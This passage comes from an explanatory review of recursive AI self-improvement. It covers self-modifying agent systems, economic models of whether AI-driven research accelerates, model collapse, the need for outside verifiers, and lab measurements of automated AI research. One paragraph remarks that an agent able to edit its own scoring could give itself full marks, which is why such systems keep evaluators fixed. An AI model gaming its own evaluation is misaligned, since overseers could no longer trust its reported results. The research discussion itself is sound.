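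Showing the agent its benchmark results did not reliably solve the problem. In separate runs, doing so raised the agent's Terminal-Bench score to 18%, but the score of an agent trying to improve on SimpleQA fell to 65.6%. Stronger models were not reliably better at making the changes. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over the open-goal task, the GPQA Diamond score fell to 60.6%, though the model used little more than one of its 30 hours. GPT-6 Astra raised the score to 70.7%.

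### How far a better scaffold can go

A scaffold can help a model use abilities it already has, but it may not make up for missing ones. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, tested this with text-based games. A language model with fixed weights rewrote the scaffold it used for playing, and could also rewrite its strategy for making those changes. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four games of moderate difficulty, but did not improve on NetHack, a dungeon game that was too hard for the model. Repeated failure also gives a system little information about which changes would help.

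Zhou also cites a study in which automatically improved scaffolds sometimes did no better than simpler ways of using extra computation on each problem, and sometimes worked well only on the tasks used to develop them. A fair test therefore needs new tasks and the same amount of computation for both scaffolds. The hyperagent experiments used new tasks but did not match the amount of computation, because the agents could make more calls to the language model as they developed.

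All the systems that people have built keep something outside the agent's control:

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Who or what verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All its software | Hardware | A proof from its axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Model weights, archive rules, proposal step | Programming tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Model weights, search method | Programming tests, including descendants' results |
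| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Model weights, scoring, usually the choice of parents | Benchmark scores |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Scaffold and the strategy for changing it | Model weights, outermost program | Game scores |
| AIDE² | The inner research agent | The hidden score | A score the inner agent cannot see |
| RSI-Env | Scaffold and model weights | Controller, training service, final benchmarks | Controller checks that it runs; the agent tests quality |

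Some of these limits are deliberate, because an agent that could edit its own scoring could give itself full marks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another system from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only in stages, so that the standard does not shift constantly.

### Whether self-improvement needs self-knowledge

Self-improvement might also stall because a system knows too little about itself, as Zhang and colleagues conjecture in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. To pass the threshold they propose, a system would have to model its own workings, simulate what it will do, notice where the simulation was wrong, and change itself accordingly.

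Part of the argument is a theorem that a self-contained program able to deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a complete description of itself and a way to carry that description out. Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models do not meet this requirement, because they cannot read or control their own weights, which would not fit in their input anyway.

The experiments in the review give mixed evidence about how well models know themselves. Models can often tell which questions they are likely to get right. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records lacked. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage when the models judged grammar. The review also reports that models revising their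 own answers usually stop improving after a few attempts, and that without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse.

The theorem requires much more than self-improvement seems to need. A program can get better without being able to turn itself into every possible program, and evolution has improved organisms that had no model of themselves. The agent in the RSI-Env knowledge run changed its own weights without reading them, by writing 48 examples for a training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that their conjecture applies within a formal model and does not guarantee better performance.

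A weaker version of the claim, that self-knowledge helps, is more convincing. Logs of their failures helped agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improve, and the hyperagents kept notes on which changes had worked. Both kinds of self-knowledge probably made the search more efficient. But an agent can use such records of results without simulating its own workings.

Stalled progress is also poor evidence for a threshold, because the systems that stalled usually had fixed tasks, fixed weights or no reliable verifier. Models that make their answers worse without outside feedback may only need someone to check the answers. The conjecture is also hard to test, because nobody has a measure of self-knowledge that would show which side of the threshold a system is on. Researchers could start by giving some agents more information about how they work and others a better verifier, then comparing how long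 each group keeps improving.

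## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs out

The hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, but their tasks were fixed, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a whole company uses AI to build better AI. In models by economists and AI researchers, that process speeds up if each improvement helps enough with finding the next one to outweigh the added difficulty of finding it.

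### Three kinds of growth

Suppose a team makes its AI 10% better. The better AI then helps to find a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another r times as large again, and so on. If r is below 1, the gains add up to

10% × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10% of a system's starting ability, and each later gain is r times the one before. At r = 0.5 the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%. At r = 0.9 the total is 100%. In both cases the system improves in every round but its ability approaches a limit. If r is 1 or more there is no limit, because every round adds at least another 10%.

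This model follows a single gain and ignores any new work by people. Economists usually assume that people keep doing research at a steady rate, and describe progress with the equation

dA/dt = cA^k.

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant that covers the steady outside effort. The exponent k is how strongly the current level affects the speed of progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

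| k | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | A becomes infinite after two years |

Because nothing real becomes infinite, k cannot stay above 1 forever, but a few years above 1 could matter a great deal. Progress continues even when k is below 1; with k = 0.5, for example, A eventually passes any finite level. Good's intelligence explosion requires k to be above 1, which does not follow from a machine being able to design a better one.

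### Multiplying around the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks k into measurable parts. In its model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capabilities with half the training computation. Each link between two quantities has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one rises when the other rises by 1%.

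Algorithmic efficiency affects further progress in two ways. The first is direct, since today's methods can make better ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of this link is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. The second way is a loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so

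k = (direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on finding new algorithms).

With invented figures of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, k is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows down unless people put in more effort. If the last figure rises to 1.4, k becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates without any extra people or chips. Because the elasticities multiply, one very low elasticity weakens the whole loop.

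Automating all AI research would therefore not guarantee acceleration, since automated researchers can run out of easy ideas too. Forecasts often concern only automation or only acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Clark's forecast doesn't contradict these, because it is about automation rather than speed.

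### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The response of capabilities to better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, this factor is about 6.5, meaning that a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points.
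3. The extra research effort that comes from one more point of capability.

The third factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

There is almost no direct evidence about this factor. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from the 16 points of progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI added nothing to productivity at the start, and took the end point, a fourfold gain, from a survey of Anthropic's engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. If r is 0.56 in the simple model above, a first gain of 10% would grow to about 23%.

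They concluded that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average, and the latest points probably added more than the first ones. If the first eight points had added nothing, the last eight would have produced the whole fourfold gain, at well over 15% each.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the inputs. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was going twice as fast. On the other hand, a more recent estimate by Anson Ho, which Cunningham and colleagues cite but do not use, has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these figures into the same formula gives:

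| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the four combinations exceeds 1, and it relies on the doubtful fourfold figure. The tenfold column probably also overstates the return to research, because it still assumes that research effort only triples each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown that much faster, each unit of effort has achieved less. So the loop is probably still below the threshold, but the estimates are too uncertain to justify high confidence.

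### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by treating improvements rather like infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case, and self-improvement amplifies itself if each gain causes a larger gain in the next round of development. The reproduction number is

R = χa ÷ σ,

where a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of this that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

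Suppose one unit of progress could make research 40% more productive, half of that gain survives, and the same unit makes the next one 25% harder to find. Then R is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. If the company keeps the same model but gets better at testing and using what it produces, so that three quarters of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold.

The formula does not include money, computing power or human effort. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the pace of research makes gains come twice as fast but also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Progress can therefore be very fast without amplifying itself, and a process that has just crossed the threshold can look ordinary. A steep line on a benchmark graph is not enough to show whether progress is amplifying itself.

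The time it takes to build each new system also limits growth. However fast research goes, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at a rate of at most (ln R) ÷ τ, where τ is the delay before the improvement starts to help with research. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double.

Cunningham and colleagues had already pointed out that elasticities can fall, making acceleration temporary. Burtsev gives an example in which progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limits. If σ is 2 ÷ (1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit, and χa stays at 5, then R is 2.5 at the start and 1.25 halfway. It drops below 1 after three fifths of the way and reaches 0.5 at four fifths. A new architecture could move the limit further away and start the process again.

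Burtsev's model can also include several companies. Suppose there are two labs, and each gain of 10 in one leads to a further gain of 7 in that lab and 4 in the other, which copies some of the first lab's ideas. Neither lab would reach the threshold alone, because 7 is less than 10. Together they gain 11 for every 10, which exceeds it. An estimate for a single company could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

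Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, Burtsev does not estimate where the real figure lies. The numerical scenarios only show what would follow from different assumptions.

### What could slow it down

AI tends to help with some parts of the work much more than others, and the other parts then limit overall progress. If training a model takes 100 days of computation and AI shrinks 50 of them to almost nothing, training still takes about 50 days. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that haven't improved slow it down.

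The same arithmetic applies to people's time. If researchers spend half their time writing code, writing it instantly would make them at most twice as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa points out in a LessWrong post that if other work were a strict bottleneck, it would also limit how much code engineers produced, however fast they coded. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are also doing work they would previously have skipped. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes in one month, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. According to The Decoder, human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

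Experiments need chips as well as ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this would slow progress depends on whether good ideas can make up for fewer experiments. A study that tried to measure this was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

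Better algorithms may also need larger models to be much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

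Money could loosen some of these limits. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips and data that make AI more capable still. This loop adds to the others, so progress could accelerate even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to cause acceleration alone. The loop through investment is slower, though, because it depends on building data centres and supplying them with power. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

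### Copies of copies

Training data could also run short. Models could write more of it, but if each model trains only on the previous model's output, the results can become less varied with each generation, a problem called *model collapse*.

A bag of marbles shows one cause. The bag starts with ten marbles, each a different colour. You draw one, write down its colour and put it back, and do this ten times. Then you fill a new bag to match your list and repeat. Each colour has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of never being drawn in the first round, so that round typically loses three or four colours, which can never return.

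The chance that two draws give different colours is one measure of variety. It starts at 90% and falls by a tenth of its current value each round, on average. After 10 rounds it is about 31%, and after 50 it is below 0.5%, so by then the marbles are almost certainly all the same colour. Zenil and colleagues show that, in general, a sample of N items loses 1/N of its variety per round. A larger sample slows the loss but does not prevent it. A language model would lose rare facts and unusual phrasings first.

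Real networks do more than copy frequencies, so they need not collapse at this rate. But the example also shows why it helps to keep real data. If each new bag consists of 10% original marbles and 90% current ones, lost colours can come back. Ignoring random variation in the draws, each round also removes a tenth of the difference between the current mix and the original, so only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds.

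The share of real data can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the initial difference is left after 99 rounds, and it keeps falling. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the shares shrink too quickly, and half of the difference never goes away. The samples must also be large enough to keep random errors small compared with the correction.

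In this example, real data can at best restore the original mix. That stops the model from getting worse, but any improvement has to come from something else.

### Why improvement needs an outside check

Zenil and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate its own output does not steer it toward improvement. When a successor trains on a model's output, its average penalty is the entropy of that output plus a term for how far the successor differs from the model. The second term is zero only if the two are identical, so perfect training produces an exact copy, and if training is imperfect, nothing makes the resulting differences improvements.

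Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. A successor that imitates all its answers perfectly will also solve 30%. If a program checks the answers and the successor learns only from the correct ones, it will probably do better. The model still wrote all the training examples, but the check added information about which answers to learn from.

According to the title of their paper, self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without a further ingredient, but this argument rules out less than that suggests. The ingredient is a way to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test them against something independent. They accept that a neural network could do this, and say that leading developers have already adopted such methods. They also point out that a system can work without people and still rely on evidence. An AI system could run a laboratory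 with no human help and still learn from its instruments that it was wrong. AlphaZero used no human games, but the rules of chess still determined who won each game it played.

Self-improvement is harder when the verifier also has to improve. Chess has a fixed standard of success, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar process has to devise the test too, deciding what to measure and which results are measurement errors. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking whether a piece of research is right from choosing what is worth checking. A better verifier helps only with the first. Nearly all the papers in their survey improve a system against a fixed outside standard, and very few let a system rewrite its own standard without human review.

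Even a long series of better agents may not show that the process of improvement has improved, because the same fixed procedure could have produced them all. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to test the improver separately from the agent, as they explain in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. The hyperagent experiments did this by moving a meta agent to a new task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rising benchmark scores could not, by themselves, show that its process of improvement had improved.

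Because verifiers vary so much between subjects, Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones, at least at first. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. The loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, so it could speed up a great deal with little effect on the rest of the economy.

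### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the measure, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but the AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

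Anthropic measured itself, using its own model as the judge. The rise may also look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below the "led" level in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it, much as all-or-nothing scoring can make a language model's ability seem to appear suddenly. The figure also covers only who does the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done.

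OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, each with a 46% success rate, agents would finish only about 21% of six-hour tasks. They finished more than that, so length is probably not the main obstacle. The kind of task seems to matter more, since the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, however, so these rates may not apply to research as a whole. Agents can also be expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000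 worth of AI a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of code and experiments, and said that people still set its research priorities.

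Agents do best when someone else has defined what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

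Choosing what to try next is closer to the judgement that Anthropic considers the main gap between current systems and one that could design its own successor. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that could see how each session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The increase between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, which cannot show that the models have better judgement than people because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

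Agents can also struggle to run a whole project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in deciding what to do and in carrying it out. In an earlier study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, so coming up with a promising idea may be easier for AI than turning it into a sound result.

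Most measurements of speed rely on staff's own estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected to the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

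METR later examined Anthropic from the inside. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.
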